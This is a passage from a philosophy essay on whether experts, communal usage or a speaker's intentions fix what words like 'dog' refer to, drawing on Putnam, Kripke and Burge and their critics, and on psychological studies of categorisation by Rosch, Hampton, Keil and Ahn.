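Twin Earth supports the claim that a speaker's surroundings help to fix reference. The claim is fairly easy to accept for water, but it is less clear what makes two animals the same kind. Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. He asks whether animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry would be tigers, and answers that it depends on the context. Dogs and wolves are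 much more alike than tigers and these Martian animals, so appealing to important properties does not solve the walker's earlier problem of deciding which animals are the same sort as the dogs in her street.

A word for a natural kind can also cover more than one hidden structure. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have similar textures but quite different chemical compositions. Putnam adds that if both H₂O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. So if a community had always lived with both dogs and tame wolves and called them all "dogs", its word might have covered both.

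Putnam's Archimedes example is closer to the case of Ms. S. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold that Archimedes knew, but modern chemists could show that it was something else. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, because by "gold" he meant something with the same hidden structure as ordinary local gold. Archimedes would eventually have had doubts himself if someone had shown him experiments in which the metal behaved differently from gold.

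But Putnam also considers an Archimedes who insists that having the familiar properties is enough to make the metal gold. He treats which Archimedes we are dealing with as a question about speakers' intentions. He can't be certain about ancient Greek, but he thinks there is no serious doubt that English speakers use words such as "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature. Ms. S may be an exception. If she intends "dog" to apply to whatever passes her tests, the hidden nature of dogs does not affect what she means. So a speaker's surroundings affect what she means partly because of how she intends to use the word.

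### How a name travels

Kripke developed his account in lectures at Princeton in January 1970, starting with names of people. He argued against the looser version of the description theory, which allows a name to refer to someone who fits the speaker's description imperfectly. He compared this version to a vote in which some of the properties that a speaker associates with a name have more weight than others. Under this version, if there is no clear winner, the name refers to nobody.

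Many speakers know too little for such a vote to work. An ordinary speaker may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". That description does not distinguish Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time, yet the speaker can still use the name to refer to Feynman. The speaker's ignorance is much like Putnam's about elms.

A speaker's beliefs about the person they name can also fit someone else. Suppose that all a speaker knows about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that somebody called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. According to the description theory, the speaker has been talking about Schmidt whenever he said "Gödel". Kripke thinks this is plainly wrong, because the speaker has been talking about Gödel and believing something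 false about him. He also gives a real example. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but these people are still referring to Peano when they use his name.

The Gödel case resembles the walker's mistake more closely than the elm case does. Her description of a dog may fit the wolf in front of her, just as the description of Gödel fits Schmidt. If a name can refer to someone who does not fit the description, perhaps her word "dog" can refer only to dogs even though her description also fits wolves.

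Kripke's alternative begins with a baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. In Kamp's restatement in *The Links of Causal Chains* (2022), the name starts as a convenient label for those present, who can then pass on the ability to use it. A person far along the chain can refer to Feynman without having met him or being able to identify him. Everyone between that person and Feynman could be equally ignorant about physics, so Kripke's account does not depend on experts.

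To preserve a name's reference, a person who hears it must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If someone hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he changes its reference. His friends may then use "Napoleon" to talk about the aardvark, even though a chain of causes leads from them back to the emperor.

The speaker can have this intention without remembering where he got the name. Kripke contrasts his view with the philosopher Peter Strawson's suggestion that a speaker could identify someone as the person another speaker refers to. Suppose a man picks up the name "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but later comes to think he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If the description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'" determines whom he refers to, he is talking about the spy. On Kripke's view he is talking about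 the orator, because the reference depends on how the name actually reached him.

Kripke also warns that borrowing a reference in this way can be circular. If everyone used "Gödel" to mean only the man to whom people attribute a certain proof, nothing would settle which man that was. The description "the trees that people around here call 'elms'" can be circular in the same way, so botanists, at least, need some other connection with the trees.

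Kripke offers his account as a better picture than the description theory, not as a complete set of conditions. Two of his examples suggest that a name can be causally linked to a person without referring to that person. He suspects that "Santa Claus", as children use it, no longer refers to the historical saint with whom the name may have begun. He also describes a teacher who tells his class that a George Smith first squared the circle, using his neighbour's name because it was the first that occurred to him. It isn't clear that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

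Putnam extends the chain to natural-kind words such as "dog" and treats it as one way speakers cooperate in fixing reference. On this view, people long ago applied an ancestor of the word to certain animals, and later speakers took it over intending to apply it to the same kind. The argument supports the claim that history matters, but we may not be able to tell from the history which kind they named, since those first animals, like the ones in the walker's street, belonged to many kinds at once.

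The chain also complicates the verdict on Ms. S. If she learned "dog" intending to use it as her parents did, and their word excluded wolves, then hers may exclude wolves too. Her refusal to listen to zoologists would not break the chain, because Kripke requires only that she intend to keep the reference. But he also allows that someone can shut himself in a room and decide to mean by "Gödel" whoever proved the theorem, though most people do not. Ms. S could do the same with "dog". Whether she means what Mr. G means would then depend on her intentions as well as on whether she accepts correction.

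### The arthritis case

Burge returns to correction by experts, but he is interested in what people think as well as what their words mean. His main thought experiment has three steps.

In the first step, a man has many ordinary and true beliefs about arthritis. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better than liver cancer. He also believes, falsely, that he has developed arthritis in his thigh. When he reports this, his doctor replies that it is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

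In the second step, Burge imagines the same man in a community that uses "arthritis" differently. Doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople there also apply the word to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the sort the man thinks he has in his thigh. He has the same body, diseases and pains, and he hears and utters the same sounds at the same times, up to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear.

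In the third step, Burge argues that the man in the imagined community does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, and probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. The word he picked up there does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does. So his thoughts differ in the two situations, although everything about him, considered apart from other people, is the same.

| | As things are | In the imagined community |
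|---|---|---|
| The patient's body, diseases and pains | The same | The same |
| The sounds he hears and makes before the doctor replies | The same | The same |
| His readiness to agree that "arthritis can occur in the thigh" | The same | The same |
| What informed people call "arthritis" | Inflammation of the joints | That and various other rheumatoid ailments |
| His statement "I have arthritis in my thigh" | False | True, if he has one of those ailments |
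| Beliefs about arthritis | Many | Probably none |

Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both situations, and only the other people change, so his case can challenge internalism. The case of Ms. S and Mr. G could not, because their dispositions differ. Burge notes that the patient could drop dead as soon as he told the doctor of his fear, so he does not even have to hear the correction.

The important change is in the content of the belief, not merely in the object it is about. Burge's essay *Other Bodies* starts from a less controversial example. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If an identical-looking rotten apple had been in its place, his belief would have been about a different apple, but he could have thought of it in the same way. In the arthritis case, by contrast, Burge claims that the patient could not think of his ailment as arthritis in the other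 community, because he would lack that notion.

The review *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Burge with Putnam. The reviewer thinks Putnam misleads by saying that meanings are not in the head. On the reviewer's reading of Burge, meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on external facts. Similarly, a euro coin can be entirely inside someone's pocket, but a forger's perfect copy of it would not be a euro.

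The case supports the claim that communal use matters, at least for notions that a person only partly understands. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) puts the view more broadly, saying that many kinds of mental state depend on a creature's relations to its physical "or in some cases social" environment. So on Burge's general position, not every thought has to depend on other people. For example, a dog can presumably see a stick without belonging to a linguistic community.

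### A private concept, or a mistake about a word?

An individualist, in Burge's sense, thinks that the content of a person's thoughts depends only on facts about that person. She is likely to question the first step. Perhaps the patient uses the sound "arthritis" for a private concept that covers both his joint trouble and similar pains in his limbs. His belief about his thigh may well then be true, and he has the same belief in both communities. Or perhaps he is wrong only about a word, because he thinks he has a certain ailment in his thigh and wrongly supposes that the English word "arthritis" applies to it. His thoughts about the ailment itself would then also be the same in both communities.

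According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Burge, ‘Individualism and the mental’* (2020), a list of questions for students, Burge's essay discusses four ways of reinterpreting the case. Part of his answer to them is in how he describes the patient. A man with a private concept would have no reason to give up his belief when the doctor corrected him. He could say, "You use the word differently, but I still have what I said I had." But Burge's patient changes his mind about his thigh and wants to know what else could be causing the pain.

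The private concept would also affect his ordinary beliefs. On the individualist's account, he and the doctor only seem to share a belief when they agree that he has had arthritis in his ankles for years, because each has a different concept in mind. A false belief about the word can also accompany a false belief about the disease. Someone who thinks that the word "whale" applies to a kind of fish usually thinks that whales are fish too.

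These replies make the individualist's account less natural, but they do not refute it. The patient might have decided on the spot that the doctor's concept was more useful than his own. Other people would see him withdraw his remark and ask a new question whether he had corrected a belief or replaced a concept. Saying "I was wrong about my thigh" would favour Burge, while "I put it badly" would strengthen the individualist's case.

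It also matters how much the patient misunderstands. Apart from thinking he has it in his thigh, he gets almost everything about arthritis right. If he had used "arthritis" for his hat, no one would take him to believe that the hat was a disease. Putnam also holds that some uses of a word are too far off for us to give it its standard extension. When the misunderstanding is large enough, it becomes more reasonable to say that the man has a word of his own, but the case doesn't settle exactly how large it must be.

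In another version, the patient makes no mistake in the actual situation. The questions from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Burge's remark that the thought experiment "might be run in reverse". We could start with a patient who has heard of arthritis only in joints and correctly believes that it occurs nowhere else, so there is no reason to reinterpret his belief. Then we imagine the same man in the community with the wider use, where he is wrong to think that what people call "arthritis" occurs only in joints. The individualist now has to say that the man keeps a private, narrow concept there, even though he would accept the local doctors' correction just as readily.

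Philosophers disagree about whether the original argument succeeds. Seymour (1992), in *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée*, considers its conclusion justified. He acknowledges objections to the argument as he states it but finds none decisive. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument falls far short of showing what people have claimed for it, and he criticises both internalists and externalists for claiming too much. Internalists who accept the case may look for another kind of mental content that stays the same in both communities, but if McKinsey is right, the case gives them no need to do so.

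Someone can accept Burge's conclusion about belief and still doubt how much it matters to psychology. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, describes externalism as the received view in semantics but treats the dispute about psychology as separate. A psychologist may want to explain why the patient rubs his thigh and makes a doctor's appointment. The patient does both in either community, so the explanation may not need to mention how other people use "arthritis".

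## Whether deference fixes reference or only helps us find it

A jeweller tests a ring and tells its owner that it is brass, so she stops calling it gold. Putnam's division of linguistic labour covers exchanges like this, and they may suggest that experts like the jeweller help to settle what everyone else means by "gold". But the exchange would go the same way if the owner's word already applied only to gold and she needed the jeweller only to find out whether her ring was gold.

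Johnston and Leslie's case depends on whether deference fixes reference or only helps us find it. If experts only help people to recognise dogs, Mr. G's willingness to accept correction makes him a better judge of animals but doesn't change what his word applies to. He and Ms. S may then have meant the same thing all along.

### Who can recognise gold

In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch find two claims in Putnam's discussion of gold: that a person can use the word competently without being able to recognise gold, and that the community as a whole can recognise it. They accept the first claim but doubt the second, since people could talk about COVID before anyone could recognise every case of it. Even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that the experts' criteria fix what everyone's word applies to. Even if only a few people in a town can hear whether a piano is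 in tune, that doesn't make "in tune" mean whatever they say it means.

Putnam writes that a speaker can rely on people who know how to test gold. Cappelen and Deutsch take him to mean that she can rely on them for information. They point out that the word "deference" appears neither in his essay nor in Burge's essay on arthritis. They also think Burge's argument would work equally well without experts. Suppose Max has heard of Alfred, a doorman in Hoboken, but knows little else about him. If Alfred's identical twin had received the name and worked at the same door, Max would have been thinking about a different man, even if everything within Max had been the same and nobody had been an expert on either twin.

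This is too generous as an account of Putnam's views, because he did at times hold that deference fixes reference, though he may not have had a good argument for it. Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, quotes a passage from the same essay in which Putnam says that, where speakers divide the labour, only the state of the whole linguistic community fixes a term's extension. In a later work, Putnam wrote that semantic deference to experts has "everything to do with fixing the reference" of "gold" in ordinary speech.

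### Two senses of "fix"

Briscoe thinks that Putnam used "fix" and "determine" in two senses without separating them. A surveyor determines where a boundary runs by measuring it, whereas a judge may determine it by ruling where it should run. A chemist determines the extension of "gold" in the surveyor's sense, by finding out which pieces of metal belong to it. But we can also ask what makes a piece of metal belong to the extension, whether or not anyone can find out that it does.

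Putnam's own account of samples explains what fixes reference without mentioning experts. According to Briscoe, the extension of "gold" on that account depends on the samples sharing an underlying structure and on the speaker intending to apply the word to exactly the things that have it. Both conditions could be met before anyone had analysed gold, so chemists aren't needed to fix the extension. Putnam seems to agree in *Reason, Truth and History*, where he denies that expert knowledge accounts for the reference of "water" and says that "the substance itself completes the job". Briscoe concludes that people divide the labour of recognising things, and that this labour is not linguistic at all.

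On this reading, the owner of the ring fully understands her own word even though she doesn't know the metal's chemical nature, because all she means by it is "metal of the same nature as this".

The elm example is harder to treat this way, because someone who cannot tell elms from beeches has no samples of elm to point to. Briscoe follows the philosopher Michael Dummett in separating it from the gold example. Elms and beeches differ visibly in their leaves and bark, so a person who confuses them has not fully learned the two English words. He can still use "elm" to pass on what others have told him, but then his word seems to depend on those people to refer to elms. The recognition-only reading is therefore most convincing for words whose speakers have met plenty of good samples, such as "dog", since both Ms. S and Mr. G have known many dogs.

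### Speakers who share a word without deferring

Cappelen and Deutsch also argue that people can share a word's meaning without deferring to experts. They imagine someone who believes that religious gurus, not doctors, are the authorities on arthritis. He is willing to defer but has chosen the wrong people. Someone else knows who the experts are but refuses to listen to them because he thinks they serve an unjust society. When either man complains of "arthritis", the word still refers to arthritis. Some words, such as "tall", have no experts. For other words, all the experts could disappear. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have talked about quotation.

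Ms. S closely resembles the person who refuses to listen. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right about him, her word "dog" may apply only to dogs, in which case she is mistaken whenever she calls a wolf a dog, even if she would never admit it.

They also doubt that anyone can say who the relevant experts are. A leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word. Nor is it enough to know the word's whole history, since a linguist could know that and nothing about joints. An English-speaking doctor is the obvious candidate, but she might carelessly use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid conditions too. If we exclude her by counting only experts who use the word correctly, something other than the experts must already determine what correct use is.

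A defender of deference could reply that Mr. G needs to know which animals are of the same kind as his neighbour's terrier, and that a zoologist who speaks only Mongolian could tell him through an interpreter. This is true, but then Mr. G is asking about animals, and his deference again seems to help him find the word's reference rather than fix it.

Cappelen and Deutsch even reject Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Their example is Alfred the Anarchist, whose neighbours have a noisy baby called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and trained himself never to form the required intention. Yet when he says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much", he is plainly talking about the baby. Someone might object that Alfred's behaviour shows he defers after all. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that he can avoid whatever behaviour is supposed to show it.

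That reply goes too far. Suppose Alfred called any child he chose "Alpha" and ignored the neighbours when they told him that their baby had been away all week. We would then doubt that he was still talking about their baby. The example shows that a speaker can share a name with others without explicitly intending to follow them, but it is less clear that he can share it without any tendency to use it as they do.

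Intending to follow someone's usage may not be enough either. Suppose Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max intends to mean whatever Bob means. When Max says "I own a dog", he still does not tell people that he owns a cat. This problem does not arise for Mr. G, because the experts he follows and English speakers in general agree that wolves are not dogs.

Cappelen and Deutsch explain how people share a meaning by appealing to the causal connections among past and present speakers, and they do not expect to find necessary and sufficient conditions. That is reasonable, but it gives little help with Ms. S. She can have the same word as everyone else without deferring, but they do not say how far her use could depart from other people's before her word became a different one.

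### What a speaker can defer to

De Brabanter and Leclercq take the opposite view, that semantic deference is the source of externalism. They can accept that much of what people call deference is merely epistemic. Thuns describes a patient whose doctor recognises arthritis reliably but has many false beliefs about it. The patient believes him when he says she has arthritis, but she would not agree that her word "arthritis" had always meant whatever he had in mind. She relies on him for the diagnosis but lets medical experts as a body settle the meaning.

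De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish three kinds of semantic deference and match each to a form of externalism. In conventional externalism, current experts' definitions fix a word's meaning. In indexical externalism, the nature of the thing fixes it. In usage-dependent externalism, common practice fixes it, as with "game", which has no agreed definition.

A speaker may also rely on her own understanding of a word instead of deferring to anyone. De Brabanter and Leclercq call this an internalist view. The same person can treat different words differently, for example deferring to common usage for "game" and to science for "water".

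Experts determine what a word refers to only under conventional externalism. On that view, if zoologists redefined "dog" to include wolves, the word's extension would change for anyone who deferred to their definitions. Under indexical externalism, experts discover what the word refers to, and a new definition could be a mistake about dogs. This is close to Briscoe's reading, although De Brabanter and Leclercq still call the speaker's attitude semantic deference.

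Their distinctions also show that someone can refuse to defer to experts but still defer to other speakers. They imagine two people arguing about whether a tomato salad is a fruit salad. One cites biology, and the other answers that this is not how people use the word "fruit". The second speaker is deferring to common usage rather than to botanists. Ms. S might do the same. If she would take back "dog" when her neighbours told her that people call such animals "wolves", their usage could exclude wolves from the extension of her word without a zoologist's help. Johnston and Leslie's example works only if she would refuse correction from her neighbours as well.

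### Where deference ends

Suppose a child defers to her father about "dog", her father defers to a vet, and the vet defers to a zoologist. The philosopher François Recanati holds that such a chain must lead to someone who uses the word without deferring, or else the word has no content. Thuns, who examines this requirement, repeats an example from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The members of a sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened" beings, but nobody understands the phrase, not even their guru. They all defer, but no one could give the phrase a meaning, so their belief is neither true nor false.

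The chain of deference cannot safely end with a single expert. In another of Woodfield's examples, a boy called Alf learns the word "synecdoche" from a teacher who misunderstands it. A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as in "all hands on deck", but the teacher uses the word for a wider class of figures called metonymies. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, a linguist tells him that it is not, and Alf accepts this. If Alf's word had taken its meaning from his teacher, his remark would have been about metonymies, and the linguist would not have contradicted it. It is more natural to say that both were talking about synecdoches and Alf changed his mind. This suggests that authority over a word's meaning belongs to specialists in general.

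But specialists defer too. An anatomist may rely on a geneticist about the ancestry of dogs, while the geneticist relies on the anatomist about their skulls. Woodfield argues that such circles need never end with someone who defers to nobody. To satisfy Recanati's requirement, we could say that everyone defers to an ideal future community that has finished its investigations. Thuns objects that what people mean now would then depend on a perfect understanding that nobody has and that may never exist. He prefers to give up the requirement and accept that many words, including scientific ones, may not have a fully settled extension.

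Deference therefore cannot explain by itself why "dog" applies to dogs. If a zoologist uses the word without deferring, something must connect her use with dogs, and it can't be just the tests she applies. If it were, her word, like Ms. S's, would apply to whatever passed her tests, however good they were, and no later discovery could show that the tests were wrong. If everyone defers to someone else, the connection must come from something other than deference.

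### Samples and the kinds they represent

Contact with dogs could provide that connection. People live with dogs, call them "dogs", and intend the word to cover other animals of the same nature. On this theory, the zoologist's word refers to dogs because she and earlier speakers applied it to real dogs, and her definition is an attempt to describe what those animals have in common. Contact is not always necessary, since Dmitri Mendeleev predicted gallium, germanium and scandium from the pattern of known elements before anyone had found them. Briscoe therefore treats contact with samples as only one way of acquiring a word for a natural kind.

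The walker met this difficulty in her street, where every animal belonged to many kinds at once. Philosophers call it the qua-problem, after the Latin word for "as", because someone who names a terrier could be naming it as a dog, as a canid or as a mammal.

"Same nature" does not always mean the same inner structure, because experts do not always classify things by their structure. Briscoe takes examples from Joe LaPorte, a philosopher who has studied how mineralogists use words. "Topaz" originally applied only to a brilliant yellow mineral, and experts now apply it to blue, brown and pink varieties of the same compound. Rubies and sapphires are also the same compound as each other, yet experts count them as different varieties, presumably because people value them so highly and notice the contrast in colour. Nobody could have predicted from the chemistry that "topaz" would come to cover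 several colours and "ruby" would not.

If people's interests decide which similarity matters, experts may have a limited role in fixing reference. Mr. G could intend "dog" to refer to animals of the same kind as the terrier, and let zoologists choose the level of classification. Their choice would help fix what the word refers to, and they would then discover which animals belong to that kind. The recognition-only reading excludes this possibility because it assumes that the speaker has already selected the kind when she points to a sample.

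### Experts as instruments

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that experts can help connect our thoughts to things but do not determine what our words mean. He holds that a thought is about elms because of a reliable causal connection between elms and thoughts of that type. That connection can pass through an instrument, as when litmus paper connects a chemist's thoughts with acids or a telescope connects an astronomer's thoughts with the moons of Jupiter. Someone who cannot recognise elms can use a botanist much as the chemist uses litmus paper, which helps to detect acids but does not determine what "acid" means.

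With zoologists' help, Mr. G stops applying "dog" to wolves, so he matches the word to dogs more closely than he could by sight alone. Ms. S has only her own senses, and wolves cause her to say "dog" about as reliably as German shepherds do, so her word seems to be connected to both.

However, a theory of this kind must allow for mistakes, or "dog" would also apply to the foxes that people take for dogs at dusk. In earlier work, Fodor proposed that mistaken uses depend on correct ones, but not the other way round. Foxes at dusk cause people to say "dog" only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still have this effect if foxes did not. But a wolf causes Ms. S to say "dog" by looking like a German shepherd, so unless she learns something new, she could not stop calling wolves "dogs" without also ceasing to call German shepherds "dogs". The test therefore gives no clear reason to call her use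 of "dog" for wolves a mistake.

### "Whatever the experts call 'dogs'"

An internalist can accept that Mr. G defers semantically and still say that his own mind sets the condition for being a dog. On this view, he means by "dog" something like "whatever the experts around here call 'dogs'". O'Madagain, in *Outsourcing Concepts*, calls this the standard account of deference and lists John Searle, David Lewis, David Chalmers and Frank Jackson among those who hold it. The account gives Mr. G's word the right extension and explains how he can mean something definite without knowing where the experts draw the line.

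O'Madagain objects that this account makes people think about words when they are thinking about things. He imagines Ned, who believes that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. Ned would probably deny that his belief had anything to do with the word "narcolepsy". A young child can believe that electricity is dangerous without any idea of meaning or reference. When Ned's doctor rejects his belief, the two are presumably considering the same thought, but the doctor does not think of narcolepsy as "whatever the experts mean by 'narcolepsy'".

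O'Madagain also asks how useful such beliefs are. If a neighbour says that artichokes can cure arthritis, someone who knows only that artichokes are vegetables can ask the grocer for some. If another neighbour says the same thing in Uzbek, which he doesn't speak, he can believe that whatever she said is true, but he won't know what to do about it. So having a phrase that picks out what someone else means is not always enough to share her belief usefully.

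Putnam raised a different objection to Searle. If "elm" meant "tree that experts call 'elm'", it could not have the same meaning as the German word "Ulme". Briscoe replies that Searle is describing what the word means for one ignorant speaker, not what it means in English. But Mr. G knows a lot about dogs, and a description that mentions only experts would leave out most of it. The internalist could more plausibly suggest "animals like my neighbour's terrier, except any that the experts exclude". Mr. G would not have to say this to himself if he were disposed to act on it. But then the internalist is saying much the same as Johnston and Leslie, who also treat deference as a disposition.

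O'Madagain proposes that other people can store the knowledge on which a person's concepts depend, much as a notebook can store a route that someone would otherwise have to memorise. This would let people have more concepts than they could manage alone. On this view, the zoologist's knowledge is part of what gives Mr. G's concept its content, whereas for Fodor she only helps him detect the animals the concept is about.

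### The accounts applied to Ms. S and Mr. G

The table assumes, as Johnston and Leslie do, that zoologists count no wolf as a dog, and that ordinary English speakers generally agree.

| What settles the meaning | Mr. G's "dog" applies to | Ms. S's "dog" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' definitions, for those who defer to them | Only dogs, because the definition excludes wolves | Dogs and some wolves, if nothing but her own understanding settles the matter |
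| Common usage, for those who defer to it | Only dogs, because that is how people use the word | Only dogs, if she accepts correction from her neighbours; otherwise whatever her own understanding covers |
| Samples and their shared nature | Only dogs, if he intends a kind narrow enough to exclude wolves | Only dogs, if she intends the same kind; doglike animals in general, if she cares only about looks |
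| Causal connections with other speakers, with or without deference | Only dogs, because he shares the common word | Only dogs, for the same reason, unless she has given the word a new use |
| A reliable causal connection, with experts as instruments | Only dogs, because experts help him withdraw the word from wolves | Unclear, because wolves and German shepherds prompt her word in the same way |
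| A description in the speaker's head | Only dogs, because his description gives experts the last word | Dogs and some wolves, because her description leaves experts out |

All six accounts can give Mr. G the narrow extension. The zoologists, his neighbours, the history of the word and the animals he learned it from all support it, so we cannot tell from his case which of them fixes the extension. To find out, we would need a case where they support different extensions, for example one where zoologists changed their definition while everyone else went on speaking as before.

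The accounts differ on what the meaning of Ms. S's word depends on when she doesn't defer to experts. If she still uses the common word, it excludes wolves, but if its meaning depends only on her own understanding, it probably includes some.

Johnston and Leslie's conclusion about heuristics does not require the second answer. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right that both speakers mean only dogs, something other than looks, smell and parentage must still exclude wolves from the extension of both words, because those criteria do not separate dogs from wolves. The two speakers would then mean the same thing, but their shared heuristics would not fix that meaning. Anyone who thinks heuristics fix meaning has to argue that the word covers wolves for Mr. G as well as for Ms. S, and none of the accounts in the table supports that.

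### Can a word used only around dogs apply to wolves?

Ms. S presumably learned "dog" from other people. Suppose she has also always lived where there are no wolves, so everything she has called a dog was a dog. Her past remarks are then equally true whether or not her word covers wolves. She would call a wolf a dog if she saw one, but so would Mr. G. The only difference is that he would take it back if an expert corrected him, and she would not.

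Refusing to take a remark back does not usually extend what a word refers to. Suppose Alfred hears a different baby, Beta, crying one night and complains about Alpha. His neighbours tell him that it was Beta, but he refuses to believe them. His refusal does not make "Alpha" a name for both babies. The comparison is not exact, because Alpha's parents named one baby, whereas the first animals that people called "dogs" belonged to several kinds. Still, it suggests that Ms. S may be wrong about wolves and unwilling to be corrected.

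Thuns gives an example that better supports a wide extension. He imagines that fishers long ago came across a species of very large fish that looked like whales and called them "whales" too. He thinks the word would have applied to these fish. Later speakers who excluded the fish might say that they had never really been whales, but Thuns thinks this would be an illusion of hindsight, because the word's extension would have changed. Speakers could also have ignored the biologists and gone on calling the fish "whales". Something similar happened with "reptile". Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to other reptiles, but people still don't ordinarily call birds reptiles.

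As a community, the fishers regularly used the word for the fish. Ms. S, by contrast, has never applied "dog" to a wolf, and nor did the people who taught her the word. If she moved to a valley full of wolves and raised children who learned "dog" from her, with wolves among their everyday examples, the children's word might well cover wolves, even if a visiting zoologist told them otherwise.

Ms. S's word "dog" could still cover wolves if she intended it to. According to meta-internalism, as Cohnitz and Haukioja use the term, a speaker's own psychological states determine whether outside factors help fix what her words refer to, and these states can be conditional. For example, a speaker may use "water" for a single underlying substance if there is one, and otherwise for whatever serves as water. Ms. S may similarly intend "dog" to refer to the kind of animal she grew up with, if those animals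 form a kind, and think that zoologists have nothing to teach her about it. Her word may then exclude wolves even though she rejects the experts. It would include them only if she intended it to apply to any animal with the look, smell and ancestry of a dog.

Ms. S's response to other people's remarks would be some evidence of whether she intends to use "dog" as they do or in her own sense. Suppose a neighbour says, "There are no dogs in that forest", and Ms. S, who has just seen her first wolf there, answers, "Yes, there are." If she thinks one of them must be wrong, she is treating "dog" as a shared word, and it probably excludes wolves for her as it does for him. If she says he may well be right in his sense, but that she calls any animal like that a dog, she has a word of her own, and its extension includes the wolf.

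## What experiments show about classifying and deferring

Researchers can put questions like those about Ms. S and Mr. G to real people. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how they classify birds, vehicles and numbers, and some have checked whether people change their answers when an expert disagrees. Most of this work concerns the heuristics people use rather than deference. Someone who accepts a zoologist's answer in an experiment may only be trusting a person who knows more about animals.

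### Good and poor examples

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate items on a list as examples of their category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. For "bird", robins averaged about 1 and penguins about 4.5. People also tend to be quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Psychologists call this difference typicality. Rosch and her colleague Carolyn Mervis explained it by family resemblance, meaning that an item is more typical the more features it shares with other members of the category.

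These findings led to the prototype theory of concepts. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes a prototype as representing a category by its central tendency, not its boundary. An animal would count as a dog if it had enough of the features dogs usually have, with the more important features counting more. If this also determined which animals the word "dog" applies to, the word would probably apply to a shaggy wolf with pricked ears.

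In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate odd numbers on the same kind of scale. They gave 3 an average of 1.6 and 447 an average of 3.7. Even people who agreed that a number is either odd or not rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. So typicality ratings do not show that membership comes in degrees, or that resemblance to a prototype decides it. Hampton, who has spent much of his career testing prototype theory, accepts this point and notes that some British citizens are more typical than others. A chihuahua can likewise be a poor example of a dog without being any less a dog.

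In an earlier study, Hampton found that people rated whales higher as typical fish than as members of the category, but rated seahorses higher as members than as typical fish. For furniture, typicality and membership ratings rose together. He concludes that people defer to biology about which animals are fish but go by similarity when they judge typicality. However, his participants had presumably learned at school that whales are not fish, so we can't tell from their answers whether biologists settled what "fish" meant for them or only told them something about whales.

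Hampton also interviewed people about eight category words, asking seven questions about each. Only half of the words had features that could serve as a necessary rule for membership, and people could not say which features those were. Armstrong and her colleagues found that people are too confident that common words have clear definitions. These findings fit Johnston and Leslie's claim that speakers can use "dog" without having conditions for being a dog in their heads, but they do not show that there are no such conditions, since a speaker might rely on a zoologist for them.

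### The raccoon and the skunk

People classify things by more than their similarity to a prototype. In a study published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered. The doctors had shaved off some of its fur, dyed the rest black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. Keil showed the children pictures of the animal before and after, and asked what it was now. Kindergarten children mostly said it had become a skunk, while children of about nine mostly said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted that doctors could turn a coffee pot into a bird feeder.

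The older children were evidently relying on something besides looks and smell, perhaps the animal's insides or its parents. This would not help them with the walker's wolf, whose parents also look doglike. The younger children's answers don't show that their word "skunk" applied to disguised raccoons. They may have thought that an operation can really change one kind of animal into another, which would be a mistake about animals rather than a difference in what the word meant.

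*To Be or Not to Be* (2026) extended this method to food, which can be natural, processed or something in between. In two studies, 189 children and adults saw or heard about foods, natural kinds and artefacts undergoing changes and said whether each was still the same thing. They judged foods differently from the other things, and the older participants also distinguished natural foods from processed ones. Findings about raccoons may therefore not apply to everything that occurs in nature.

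Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues asked why some features matter more than others in classification. In one experiment, people read about imaginary animals that tend to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Some also read that eating fruit tends to cause the sticky feet, which allow the animals to build their nests. People then judged how likely an animal was to belong to the kind if it lacked one of the three features. Those who had read about the causes thought an animal that did not eat fruit was less likely to belong than one that did not build nests, although the description presented all three features as equally common. Those who had not read about the causes showed no such pattern.

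If people treat dogs in the same way, they should give more weight to an animal's ancestry, which helps cause its muzzle and bark, than to its collar, which is an effect of living with people. But this would only show how people judge. Someone could give ancestry the most weight without knowing which ancestors separate dogs from wolves.

### How common a sign is, and how much it tells us

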